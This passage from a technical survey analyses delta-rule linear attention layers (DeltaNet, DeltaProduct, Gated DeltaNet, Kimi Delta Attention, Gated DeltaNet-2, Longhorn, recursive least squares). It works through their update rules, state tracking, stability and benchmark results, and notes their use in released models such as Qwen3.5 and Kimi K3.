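DeltaNet nearly matched the transformer in perplexity but not on the recall tasks SWDE and FDA. It was also weaker than GLA on both, which is surprising for a rule meant to improve recall. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* attributes this to GLA's state, which was twice as large. GLA's transition matrix treats every entry separately, so a GPU can split a large state into pieces. DeltaNet's matrix mixes the columns, which makes large states harder to compute efficiently. The results at 340 million parameters support this explanation,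 since DeltaNet was better on all three recall tasks when both layers had convolutions and states of the same size.

DeltaNet's advantage in perplexity is less certain. At 340 million parameters, DeltaNet had lower perplexity than GLA when both used convolutions (28.24 vs. 29.47), but higher perplexity when neither did (29.08 vs. 28.65). Adding convolutions, which have nothing to do with the recall error, thus shifted the comparison by at least as much as the difference between the write rules.

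A DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 59.8 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a transformer with the same training setup. DeltaNet also performed poorly on texts longer than those in training. The paper's tentative explanation was that DeltaNet had no way to forget. Later versions added a decay gate for this purpose.

### How much of the state a trained model uses

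If a larger state improves recall, we would expect trained models to use all of the state they have. In *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, Nazari and Rusch (2026) measured how much they use with the effective rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of S divided by the largest squared singular value. The singular values give the strength of the matrix along its different directions. A matrix with a single direction has an effective rank of 1, and a 128 × 128 matrix with equal strength in all directions has an effective rank of 128.

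In a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters and 128 key dimensions per memory, the memories' effective rank averaged 5.3% of the maximum, or about 7 directions, and ranged from 1% to 16%.

A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 1 has an effective rank of only 2.3, yet it can still store something in every direction, so a low effective rank does not mean that 95% of the state is empty. Removing part of the state tests this more directly. Nazari and Rusch deleted half the key dimensions in a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay gate to DeltaNet, and then briefly fine-tuned the model. Average accuracy on common benchmarks fell only from 59.4% to 58.3% with the best selection method, and to 57.8% when the dimensions were chosen at random.

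Recall from long texts declined much more. With one of the better selection methods, accuracy at finding a single fact in 4,000 tokens fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. Qwen3.5 9B, which combines Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention, still found the fact every time after the same reduction, possibly because its attention layers do most of the recall. Next-token prediction and short benchmarks therefore seem to need much less of the state than retrieval does, so a good perplexity is weak evidence that a layer stores its pairs accurately.

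### Parity and steps larger than 1

State tracking means working out the current state of a system from a sequence of changes to it. The simplest case is parity, where the model must output after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Permutations are harder. If three cups stand in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B, so the model must account for the order of the changes.

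DeltaNet with write strengths between 0 and 1 cannot solve parity for inputs of every length. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves this for all finite-precision, fixed-depth linear recurrences whose transition matrices have only real, nonnegative eigenvalues. The proof uses a long run of ones as input. Each one applies the same matrix, and without negative eigenvalues the state settles down or drifts steadily in one direction. Eventually, successive states become indistinguishable at finite precision, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

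Grazzi and colleagues removed the limit by doubling β, so that it ranges from 0 to 2. For a key of length 1, the eigenvalue 1 − β then ranges from 1 to −1. The transition matrix still cannot lengthen any vector, so the recurrence stays stable, and the change requires no extra computation. At β = 2 the matrix is a reflection, which reverses the component along k and leaves the rest unchanged.

A single key is then enough for parity. Suppose the layer writes nothing when it reads a 0, and writes the value ½ with β = 2 when it reads a 1. If the memory returned r for the key before the write, it now returns

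r + 2(½ − r) = 1 − r

Starting from an empty state, the reading switches between 0 and 1 at each 1 in the input, so it equals the parity of the ones seen so far. With β = 1, the reading would become ½ at the first 1 and stay there, so the memory would return the stored value exactly but would not track parity.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. They scaled scores so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The larger eigenvalue range raised DeltaNet's parity score from 0.017 to 1.000 in the best of three runs. On modular arithmetic without brackets, where the model evaluates sums and products that wrap around at a fixed number, the score rose from 0.314 to 0.971. Mamba with negative eigenvalues also solved parity but reached only 0.241 on the arithmetic, which is consistent with the limits of a diagonal matrix.

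A swap of two objects is also a single reflection. With the key (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the transition matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps two columns of the state. A single DeltaNet layer with the larger range learned to track five objects when every change was a swap. With the original range, even five layers generalized only slightly beyond the training length.

The benefit for language models was less clear. At 1.3 billion parameters, Wikitext perplexity hardly changed (18.54 with the original range, 18.57 with the larger one) and average benchmark accuracy fell from 53.1% to 52.4%. Perplexity worsened slightly on trivia questions but improved on code and mathematics, which Grazzi and colleagues had expected to benefit because they involve more state tracking.

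### Several steps per token

Cycling three objects takes two swaps, and each swap is one reflection, so one reflection per token is not enough. Grazzi and colleagues showed that rearranging m objects takes at most m − 1 reflections. When they spread each permutation of five objects over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet generalized well to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. With one token per permutation, every model failed before 30 permutations.

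Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, built the extra steps into the layer. For each token, DeltaProduct computes several keys, values and write strengths, and applies the delta rule to them in turn:

S ← S + β_j (v_j − S k_j) k_jᵀ, for j = 1, …, n

Each token's transition matrix is the product of n DeltaNet transition matrices. The code treats each token as n tokens, runs the ordinary DeltaNet recurrence, and keeps every n-th output, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n.

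Siems and colleagues present this as several steps of gradient descent, but each step has a different loss because it uses its own key-value pair. The extra steps make the layer more expressive only when their keys point in different directions. If two steps use the same key of length 1, they multiply the old value there by (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2), which a single step can also do. For example, two steps with β = 0.5 erase as much as one with β = 0.75.

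Siems and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Single-layer models needed two steps per token to track three objects and four to track five, as the theory predicts. The general bound for four objects is three steps, but two were enough because the 24 permutations of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and each of those rotations is a composition of two reflections.

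The trained layer had learned this solution. In one of its memories, both write strengths were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys. When Siems and colleagues restricted β to between 0 and 1, the models failed even at the training length, however many steps they took.

Adding layers was a poor substitute. Siems and colleagues proved that two DeltaNet layers can in principle track three objects, but the trained models needed three layers to do so, and even models with five layers did not learn to track four objects.

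On ordinary text, DeltaProduct's perplexity was modestly better than that of a DeltaNet with the same number of parameters. The gain was larger on long texts. After training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the model with three steps per token lost little accuracy in prediction up to 16,384 tokens. Siems and colleagues suggest that this is because it forgets faster. Erasing a state with 128 key dimensions takes 128 steps along orthogonal keys, so DeltaNet needs 128 tokens and three-step DeltaProduct needs 43.

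### Why tracking eventually fails

These layers can track a state for a long time, but they cannot repair small errors in it. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved this for every recurrence that is linear in its state apart from an added constant. Consider a sequence of changes that ends where it began, such as two identical swaps. Its combined effect on the hidden state h has the form Ah + b. If the layer tracks perfectly, this map must return each of the correct hidden states c and c′ to itself:

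Ac + b = c and Ac′ + b = c′

Subtracting the equations gives A(c − c′) = c − c′, so the map leaves the difference between the two states unchanged. If rounding or imperfect training has moved the hidden state slightly from c towards c′, the map preserves that error, and further errors can add up.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of length up to 60 and recorded the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%. On parity, Gated DeltaNet reached 1,000, the longest length tested. On permutations of three objects, it did not learn the task with one layer and reached 200 with two. A gated version of DeltaProduct reached 400 with one layer. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which can pull the state back towards the correct value. They reached 1,000 on every task, but their updates do not combine into matrix products, so they cannot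 use DeltaNet's parallel method.

### Why recall does not explain the larger steps

For a key of length 1, a step of β = 1 removes all of the recall error on the current pair, a step of 1.5 leaves a quarter of it, and a step of 2 leaves all of it. In the parity example, when the input bit is 1, the recall error is ⅛ both before and after the write. A better fit to the current pair therefore cannot explain why steps larger than 1 help.

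Overshooting on one pair sometimes improves the fit to several over the repeated rounds of Kaczmarz's method. For the keys a and b of the worked example, the best step size is about 1.11, which in the long run multiplies the error by 0.11 per round, compared with 0.36 for full steps of 1. But this does not justify overshooting in DeltaNet in terms of recall error, because DeltaNet normally makes only one pass. Nor does it justify the write strengths close to 2 in the trained DeltaProduct layer, because repeated steps never converge when the step size is exactly 2.

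The transition matrix gives a better explanation. With β up to 2, it can reverse or exchange the state's existing contents, and several such steps can rotate them. These operations are useful even when the recall error does not fall. The failure of DeltaProduct with β between 0 and 1 supports this explanation. Those models also took several gradient steps per token, and each step reduced the recall error on its own pair, but they could not perform reflections.

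The gradient-descent view still helped in designing the layer, since it suggested taking more than one step per token. But exact state tracking happens at β = 2, the stability limit, where a gradient step no longer reduces the loss.

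## Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention: adding forgetting to the gradient step

DeltaNet can replace the value at one key, but clearing its whole memory takes at least one token per key dimension. This is slow when a text changes subject and most of the stored pairs become useless. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay gate α_t, a number between 0 and 1 that the slow weights compute for each token. Their layer, Gated DeltaNet, uses the update

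S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

With α = 1 this is DeltaNet. As α approaches 0, the layer discards everything except the new pair.

### Shrink first, then correct

Let S̃_t = α_t S_{t−1} be the shrunken state. The update then becomes

S_t = S̃_t + β_t (v_t − S̃_t k_t) k_tᵀ

This is the delta rule with S̃_t in place of S_{t−1}. The layer shrinks its state, then takes one gradient step on the recall error, starting from the shrunken state.

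Yang and colleagues describe α as an adaptive weight decay. Weight decay is a common technique in ordinary training that shrinks all weights a little at every step. The usual form takes the gradient at the weights as they were before shrinking:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

The two results differ by β_t(1 − α_t)(S_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ. This difference hardly matters in ordinary training, because the decay per step is tiny. When Yang and colleagues trained the slow weights of their models, weight decay removed at most 0.004% of each weight per step. But a decay gate can remove half of the state at a single token.

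The third write of the earlier worked example shows how the gated rule differs from ordinary weight decay. The state is (5.56, 2.08), which returns 5.56 for the key a = (1, 0) and 5 for b = (0.6, 0.8). The new value at a is 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the gated rule halves the state to (2.78, 1.04), reads 2.78 at a, and writes the error of −1.78. The new state is (1, 1.04), which returns the correct value of 1 for a and 1.432 for b. Ordinary weight decay would measure the error before halving the state and get 1 − 5.56 = −4.56. Its new state would be (−1.78, 1.04), which returns −1.78 for a, because it subtracts the whole old value from a state that has already lost half of it.

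For the same reason, ordinary weight decay could not clear the memory. Setting α = 0 would leave β(v − S_{t−1}k)kᵀ, which still contains the old value with its sign reversed.

In the example, decay also makes the readout for b less accurate. After the third write, it is 1.432 with decay and 2.264 without, while the correct value is 5. A single number α shrinks everything in the state, whether or not the layer will use it again.

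One can also write the gated rule as a single gradient step from the old state S_{t−1}, on a loss with two terms:

((1 − α)/2) ‖S‖² + (αβ/2) ‖Sk − v/α‖²

Here ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S. Subtracting the gradient at S_{t−1} from S_{t−1} gives the Gated DeltaNet update. The rule is ordinary weight decay with a smaller step, αβ, and a larger target, v/α, which makes up for the shrinkage. With decay, the layer still does gradient descent, but on a loss that trades accurate recall against a small state. If a text repeats one key-value pair with a key of length 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the memory's output for that key settles at 0.91 times the value. The layer returns the exact value after every write only when β = 1.

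### What forgetting and correcting each contribute

Yang and colleagues compared Gated DeltaNet with DeltaNet, which has no decay gate, and with Mamba2, which has one but lacks the delta rule's correction. Mamba2's update is essentially linear attention with decay, S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ. All models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The table gives Wikitext perplexity, average accuracy on common-sense questions, and average accuracy on six tasks that require finding information in a document.

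| Model | Wikitext perplexity | Common sense | Recall from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 17.71 | 52.14 | 26.2 |
| Mamba2 | 16.56 | 54.89 | 29.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.42 | 55.32 | 30.6 |
| Transformer | 18.53 | 52.25 | 37.0 |

Forgetting accounts for most of the improvement in perplexity. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity is 1.29 points lower than DeltaNet's but only 0.14 lower than Mamba2's. Mamba2 also beats DeltaNet at recall from documents, even though DeltaNet's write rule minimizes a recall error. Yang and colleagues suggest that small models often fail these tasks by repeating themselves, which hides differences between write rules. The transformer remains well ahead on recall, as it was in the 2024 experiments.

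Needle tests distinguish the two mechanisms better. In each test, the model reads a long filler text containing one key-value pair, the needle, and must give the value at the end. The filler is either a few repeated sentences or real essays, and the value is either a number or a long random identifier.

| Needle and filler | Length | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repeated filler | 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
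| Number in essays | 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Identifier in essays | 2,000 tokens | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Identifier in essays | 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repeated filler contains almost nothing new to store, so decay has no benefit and can only weaken the stored needle. The stored value shrinks exponentially with distance, and a constant α of 0.999 would leave 0.03% of it after 8,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute Mamba2's low score to this decay. Mamba2's additive write probably contributes too, since it stores every repetition in full. Gated DeltaNet scores only 7 points below DeltaNet, so its gate must have learned to stay very close to 1 on such text.

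Essays bring new content with nearly every token. DeltaNet stores all of it and cannot clear any of it quickly, so its score drops to 18.6. Mamba2 does better because it can forget, but Gated DeltaNet, which both forgets and corrects, is far ahead of either at 92.2. This is the best evidence in the paper that forgetting and correction complement each other. However, Gated DeltaNet's score on the same test falls to 29.6 at 8,000 tokens, twice the training length.

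Identifiers are harder to store than numbers, and correcting matters more here. At 4,000 tokens, Mamba2 finds 4.6% of them, while DeltaNet, which has no forgetting, finds 22.4%.

### A decay rate for every key channel

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced the single decay gate with one for each of the d_k key channels. A key channel is one coordinate of the key, and corresponds to one column of the state. The team works at Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, and named the layer Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Its update is

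S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where Diag(α_t) is the diagonal matrix that multiplies column j of the state by the j-th decay factor. The gradient reading stays the same, with S̃_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) as the starting point. If all the decay factors are equal, the layer is Gated DeltaNet.

The finer gate lets a layer keep some kinds of information longer than others. If the keys for names mostly use one group of channels and the keys for punctuation another, the layer can keep the names while quickly forgetting the punctuation. But each decay factor applies to a channel, not to a stored pair, so uneven decay distorts pairs whose keys use several channels. Suppose the state is (3, 4), which stores 5 at b = (0.6, 0.8) and returns 0 for the orthogonal key c = (0.8, −0.6). Decay factors of 1 and 0.5 change the state to (3, 2). Querying with b now returns 3.4, and querying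 with c returns 1.2, although nothing was stored there. A uniform factor of 0.68 would also lower the value at b to 3.4 but leave the value at c at 0. Per-channel decay can thus create interference between orthogonal keys, unless the slow weights are trained to produce keys that suit the channels.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested KDA in models with three KDA layers for every layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that stores past keys and values in compressed form. They compared this design with the same model using only MLA and with a version that replaced KDA with Gated DeltaNet. Each model had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

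| Benchmark | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet and MLA | KDA and MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of all long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

KDA's design scored highest on most benchmarks. It needs up to 75% less memory for past keys and values than attention alone, and generates text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. Its long-text result also depends on the model's MLA layers having no position information, which leaves only KDA's decay to make recent tokens stand out. When these layers used the usual rotary position encoding, the long-text average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below the average for attention alone.

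Results from smaller models also favor KDA, but less clearly. Sun and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet and KDA once each at two sizes, also with one MLA layer for every three delta-rule layers. On common benchmarks, KDA was slightly worse at 340 million parameters (43.14% vs. 43.51%) and slightly better at 1.3 billion (53.19% vs. 52.79%). On retrieval from 16,000 tokens, KDA scored 44.9 and Gated DeltaNet 42.4, but at 4,000 tokens the two were level, and Gated DeltaNet was much better at tracking variables. Finer decay seems to help mainly over long distances.

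### Use in released models

These layers have moved quickly from research into large released models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one layer of gated softmax attention, according to the model cards for its versions with 397 billion, 35 billion and 27 billion parameters.

Moonshot uses KDA in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) names it as one of two architectural advances behind the model. K3 has 23 blocks of three KDA layers and one MLA layer, followed by a final MLA layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes the layer counts from K3's released configuration, and the order comes from SGLang, a system for running language models. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro of November 2026 keeps all the KDA layers and changes only the others, which now use sparse attention that selects up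 to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query.

| Model | Delta-rule layers | Softmax attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 30 Gated DeltaNet | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 KDA | 24, sparse |

The later Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers, also combines Gated DeltaNet with gated attention, according to a listing by the cloud provider Vultr. The listing does not give the ratio of the two.

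Experiments give some support to using about three KDA layers for each attention layer. In the ablations of *Kimi Linear*, 16-layer models reached a validation perplexity of 5.65 at this ratio, compared with 5.77 for attention alone and 5.82 with 15 KDA layers for each attention layer. The mix also saves memory. According to SGLang, the memory K3 needs for past text grows by 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used MLA.

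None of these models relies on the delta rule alone. *Kimi Linear* explains that it keeps some full-attention layers because the main weakness of purely linear attention is retrieval from long texts. The released models therefore show that most layers can use the delta rule at the largest scale, but they cannot show how accurately the delta-rule layers store their key-value pairs.

### Separate gates for erasing and writing

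In all the rules so far, one number β controls both how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes. This link follows from the squared error, whose gradient, (Sk − v)kᵀ, gives the old value Sk and the new value v the same weight and changes the state along the same key used for reading. Newer layers loosen the link, so it is no longer obvious that their updates are gradient steps.

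A general test settles the matter. Suppose that a layer reads the state at a vector p and removes the result along a vector r, so that the erasing part of its update is −(Sp)rᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is −(Σ_l S_il p_l) r_j, and its derivative with respect to S_il is −p_l r_j. If the update is minus the gradient of some loss, these are second derivatives of the loss, which do not depend on the order of differentiation. Exchanging j and l must then leave the number unchanged:

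p_l r_j = p_j r_l for all j and l

This holds only if p and r lie along the same line. Otherwise the update is not the gradient of any loss.

Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, gave the layer an erase gate g_t with one entry per key channel and a write gate w_t with one entry per value channel. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry and S̃_t for the decayed state of KDA, the update is

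p_t = g_t ⊙ k_t

S_t = S̃_t + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̃_t p_t) k_tᵀ

The layer reads the state at the gated key p but changes it along the full key k. These vectors are parallel only if the erase gate has the same value, say β, in every channel that the key uses. In that case the update is a gradient step on (β/2)‖Sk − (w ⊙ v)/β‖². Otherwise it is not a gradient step. The write gate w doesn't affect whether the update is a gradient step, since it only changes the value to be stored.

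Gated DeltaNet-2 takes a gradient step on the squared error at the gated key, ½‖Sp − w ⊙ v‖², with a different step size for each column. The gradient is (Sp − w ⊙ v)pᵀ, and its column j contains the factor p_j = g_j k_j. Multiplying column j by a step size of 1/g_j turns pᵀ into kᵀ and gives exactly the layer's update. For a key of length 1, each write still reduces the error at the gated key, multiplying it by 1 − Σ_j g_j k_j².

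Hatamizadeh and colleagues offer another derivation, in which the new state minimizes

‖S − S̃‖² − 2⟨Sk, w ⊙ v − S̃p⟩

The first term keeps the state near its decayed version, and the second favors moving it in the direction of the correction. But this derivation treats the error as a fixed vector. For any matrix G, the state S̃ + G minimizes ‖S − S̃‖² − 2⟨S, G⟩, so every possible update has an objective of this form, and having one doesn't show whether the layer descends on a recall error. Yang and colleagues give objectives of the same form for DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Reading those two layers as gradient descent is correct because of the squared error, not because they have objectives of this form.

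RWKV-7, a recurrent language model from about the same time as Gated DeltaNet, departs further from a gradient step. Yang and colleagues write its rule as

S_t = S_{t−1}(Diag(α_t) − p_t r_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

The layer reads at p, erases along r and writes along k. *Kimi Linear* lists this update as a gradient step on a squared error plus a penalty on the size of the undecayed state, which would make it similar to ordinary weight decay. That description is exact only if p, r and k lie along the same line. When r and k differ, giving each column its own step size does not make it exact. The gradient of the squared error for one pair is a single outer product, even after its columns are rescaled, whereas the layer's erase and write terms, −(Sp)rᵀ + vkᵀ, are in general a sum of two.

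Suppose the state (3, 4) stores the value 5 at the key b = (0.6, 0.8), and the layer writes the same pair again without decay. Let r be (0.6, 0.4), which is b with its second channel halved. The layer reads 5, subtracts 5r = (3, 2), and adds 5b = (3, 4). The state becomes (3, 6), and reading at b now returns 6.6. A gradient step on the recall error would have left the state unchanged, because the memory was already correct. Training may align r with k, but the rule does not require it.

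KDA falls between these cases. Its update passes the test when treated as two steps, first shrinking the state and then taking a gradient step on the recall error. It fails when treated as a single step from the undecayed state, because Diag(α)k and k usually point in different directions.

Sun and colleagues give each channel its own write strength while keeping the update a gradient step. Their layer, FG²-GDN, multiplies both the key and the value by the square roots of the write strengths, then applies the delta rule to the rescaled pair with a step size of 1. They compare this with optimizers that use a different learning rate for each weight, but the comparison fits Gated DeltaNet-2 better, since FG²-GDN's rule is a plain gradient step on the squared error of the rescaled pair. They chose the symmetric form for speed, because it lets them reuse KDA's parallel code.

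### States that grow without new writes

Whether an update is a gradient step can affect whether erasing enlarges the state. In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, erasing cannot enlarge the state when β is between 0 and 1 and keys have length 1. Zhang, Hao and colleagues proved in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (November 2026) that erasing in Gated DeltaNet-2 can make the state larger.

The state (0.8, −0.6) returns 0 for b = (0.6, 0.8). If the layer erases at b and writes nothing, a single β leaves the state unchanged because there is nothing to erase. With an erase gate of (0.9, 0.1), the layer instead reads at p = (0.54, 0.08), which returns 0.384. Subtracting 0.384b from the state gives (0.570, −0.907). The state's length has grown by 7%, and reading at b now returns −0.384.

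Zhang and colleagues derived the largest factor by which one such erasure can enlarge a state:

½ (√(μ² + γ²) + √((2 − μ)² + γ²))

Here μ = kᵀp, and γ is the length of the part of p orthogonal to k. The factor is 1 if γ = 0 and greater than 1 otherwise. For the key and gate above, it is 1.10. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a sequence of two alternating updates that makes the state grow exponentially after a single write, even though every gate lies between 0 and 1.

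Such growth requires gates that change from token to token. With a fixed erase gate, the weighted sum Σ_j g_j‖S_j‖², where S_j is column j of the state, never increases while the layer writes nothing. In the example, this sum falls from 0.612 to 0.374 even though the state's ordinary length grows. Each erasure is a well-behaved gradient step when size is weighted by that token's gate, but the weights change with the gate at the next token, so increases in ordinary length can accumulate.

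They did add up in training. With sequences of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs of Gated DeltaNet-2 and 4 of 8 post-training runs ended in numerical failure. Failures occurred both in purely recurrent models and in models with some attention layers. Zhang and colleagues replayed the sequence that ended one of the runs and found that the state overflowed at token 52,736. Average growth of 0.17% per token is enough to take a number from 1 to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic in that many tokens. When they replayed the sequence with all writes after the first 64 tokens set to zero, the state still grew, whereas the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed in the same test.

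The state's growth also damaged the memory before the state overflowed. Its effective rank fell to nearly 1, so a single direction dominated. The training loss showed little sign of this, and one run finished normally even though an entry of its state had reached 3 × 10³⁶.

Zhang and colleagues restore the squared error by splitting the erase gate g evenly between reading and erasing, using u = √g ⊙ k for both. The core of the update is then a gradient step on ½‖Su − w ⊙ v‖², which is nearly the form that Sun and colleagues had chosen for speed. However, a channel with a small erase gate can then hardly take in new content either. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second write along k − u, which is stronger in channels that decay faster. This write is purely additive and is the gradient step of the inner-product loss, so the complete rule descends on a squared error plus an inner-product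 loss. Decay limits the growth of the additive part. For values of length at most V, the state's length after T tokens is at most V√(3T/2).

In purely recurrent models with 1.6 billion parameters, the change raised Gated DeltaNet-2's average retrieval score at 128,000 tokens from 4.82 to 11.62. KDA, which uses a single β for erasing and writing, scored 9.96 and had the lowest Wikitext perplexity of the three (7.68, compared with 7.76 for the stable version and 7.80 for the original Gated DeltaNet-2). Hatamizadeh and colleagues had found Gated DeltaNet-2 better than KDA overall in models with 1.3 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether separate gates are worth their added complexity, especially on long sequences, where the original version was least stable.

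## Longhorn, preconditioned DeltaNet and MesaNet: better optimizers for the recall error

A DeltaNet write usually leaves some recall error for the current pair and for earlier keys. If DeltaNet works because it reduces recall error, reducing it further should give a better language model. Longhorn tests this by solving a small problem exactly at each token instead of taking a gradient step. Preconditioned versions of DeltaNet and a layer called MesaNet also take the earlier pairs into account.

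### Longhorn: an exact solution for the current pair

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, define the new state as the matrix S that minimizes

‖S − S_{t−1}‖² + β_t ‖S k_t − v_t‖²

The first term keeps the new state close to the old one, and the second reduces the recall error on the current pair. (Longhorn has a separate β for each row of S, but the rows are independent problems, so one β is enough for the derivation.) At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

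S = S_{t−1} + β (v − Sk) kᵀ

This resembles the delta rule, but the error on the right is the one that remains after the write. Let e = v − S_{t−1}k be the error before the write and e′ = v − Sk the error after it. Multiplying the equation by k and subtracting the result from v gives e′ = e − β‖k‖²e′, so

e′ = e / (1 + β‖k‖²)

S_t = S_{t−1} + (β / (1 + β‖k‖²)) (v − S_{t−1}k) kᵀ

The exact solution is thus a delta-rule write with the step size β/(1 + β‖k‖²). This write cannot overshoot the value, because it divides the error by a number that is at least 1, so the error keeps its sign. A state that overshot also could not minimize the objective, because it would be further from the old state than one that returned the value exactly, and its recall error would be larger.

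(The table of objectives in *Gated Delta Networks* prints a minus before Longhorn's second term. With a minus, the objective would reward recall error, so the formula needs a plus.)

For a key of length 2 and β = 1, Longhorn's step reduces the error to a fifth of its previous value, whereas DeltaNet's multiplies it by −3. Longhorn is therefore stable without normalized keys. But DeltaNet learns its write strength, so with a suitable β it can make every write that Longhorn can. Longhorn's exact solution also changes the state only along k, like any delta-rule write, so it protects other keys no better than DeltaNet does.

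Liu and colleagues trained their models with an approximation of this step. To run the recurrence in parallel, they kept only the diagonal of kkᵀ, so column j of the state shrinks by the factor 1 − εk_j², where ε is the step size. This factor acts as a decay gate computed from the key. Suppose the state (3, 4) already returns the correct value, 5, for the key b = (0.6, 0.8), and the layer writes the same pair again with ε = 0.5. The exact rule would leave the state unchanged, but the approximation changes it to (3.96, 4.72), which returns 6.15.

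Longhorn's results therefore provide little evidence about exact minimization. At 1.3 billion parameters, Longhorn averaged 52.35% on eight benchmarks, Mamba 52.25% and a transformer 53.03%. Liu and colleagues also report that Mamba needed 1.8 times as much training data as Longhorn to reach the same perplexity. At 350 million parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, Longhorn's validation loss was 2.859 and Mamba's was 2.868, so Longhorn's perplexity was about 1% lower.

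### Recursive least squares: protecting the earlier keys

Longhorn's first term makes every change to the state equally costly. A change does harm only if it alters what the memory returns for keys that are in use, so a better penalty would measure the change at those keys. Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, derive such a rule. With e_t = v_t − S_{t−1}k_t as the error before the write, they choose the change Δ that minimizes

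½‖e_t − Δk_t‖² + ½ Σ_{i<t} ‖Δk_i‖² + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term is the recall error on the new pair after the write. The second adds up the squared changes at all earlier keys, and the third is a small penalty that guarantees a unique solution.

The earlier values do not appear because the old state minimized the recall error over the earlier pairs. Moving away from that minimum raises the error by exactly the second and third terms. The new state therefore minimizes the total recall error over all pairs so far, plus (λ/2)‖S‖². The layer also does not have to store the earlier keys individually, since the second term depends on them only through the matrix Σ k_i k_iᵀ.

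Let P_t be the inverse of λI + Σ_{i≤t} k_i k_iᵀ, so that P_0 = I/λ. The solution is

k̃_t = P_{t−1}k_t / (1 + k_tᵀP_{t−1}k_t)

S_t = S_{t−1} + (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k̃_tᵀ

P_t = P_{t−1} − (P_{t−1}k_t)(P_{t−1}k_t)ᵀ / (1 + k_tᵀP_{t−1}k_t)

This is recursive least squares, a method from 1950. It reads at the key k but writes along a different vector, k̃. If P_{t−1} were βI, the formula for k̃ would give Longhorn's step exactly. Longhorn therefore computes each write as if no earlier keys had been stored.

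The three writes from the earlier example show the difference. The keys are again a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and λ is close to zero.

| Write | Write key k̃ | State | Reads a | Reads b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at a | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 at b | (0, 1.25) | (4, 3.25) | 4 | 5 |
| 1 at a | (0.5, −0.375) | (2.5, 4.375) | 2.5 | 5 |

In the second write, k̃ is orthogonal to a, so the layer corrects b without disturbing a. In the third, k̃ is orthogonal to b, so b keeps its value of 5, whereas the delta rule's third write pulled it down to 2.264. But the reading for a is now 2.5, the mean of its old value 4 and its new value 1, so the layer returns the wrong value for the fact that changed. Recursive least squares still has the lowest summed recall error over the three pairs, at 2.25, compared with 8.24 for the delta rule and 37 for the additive write.

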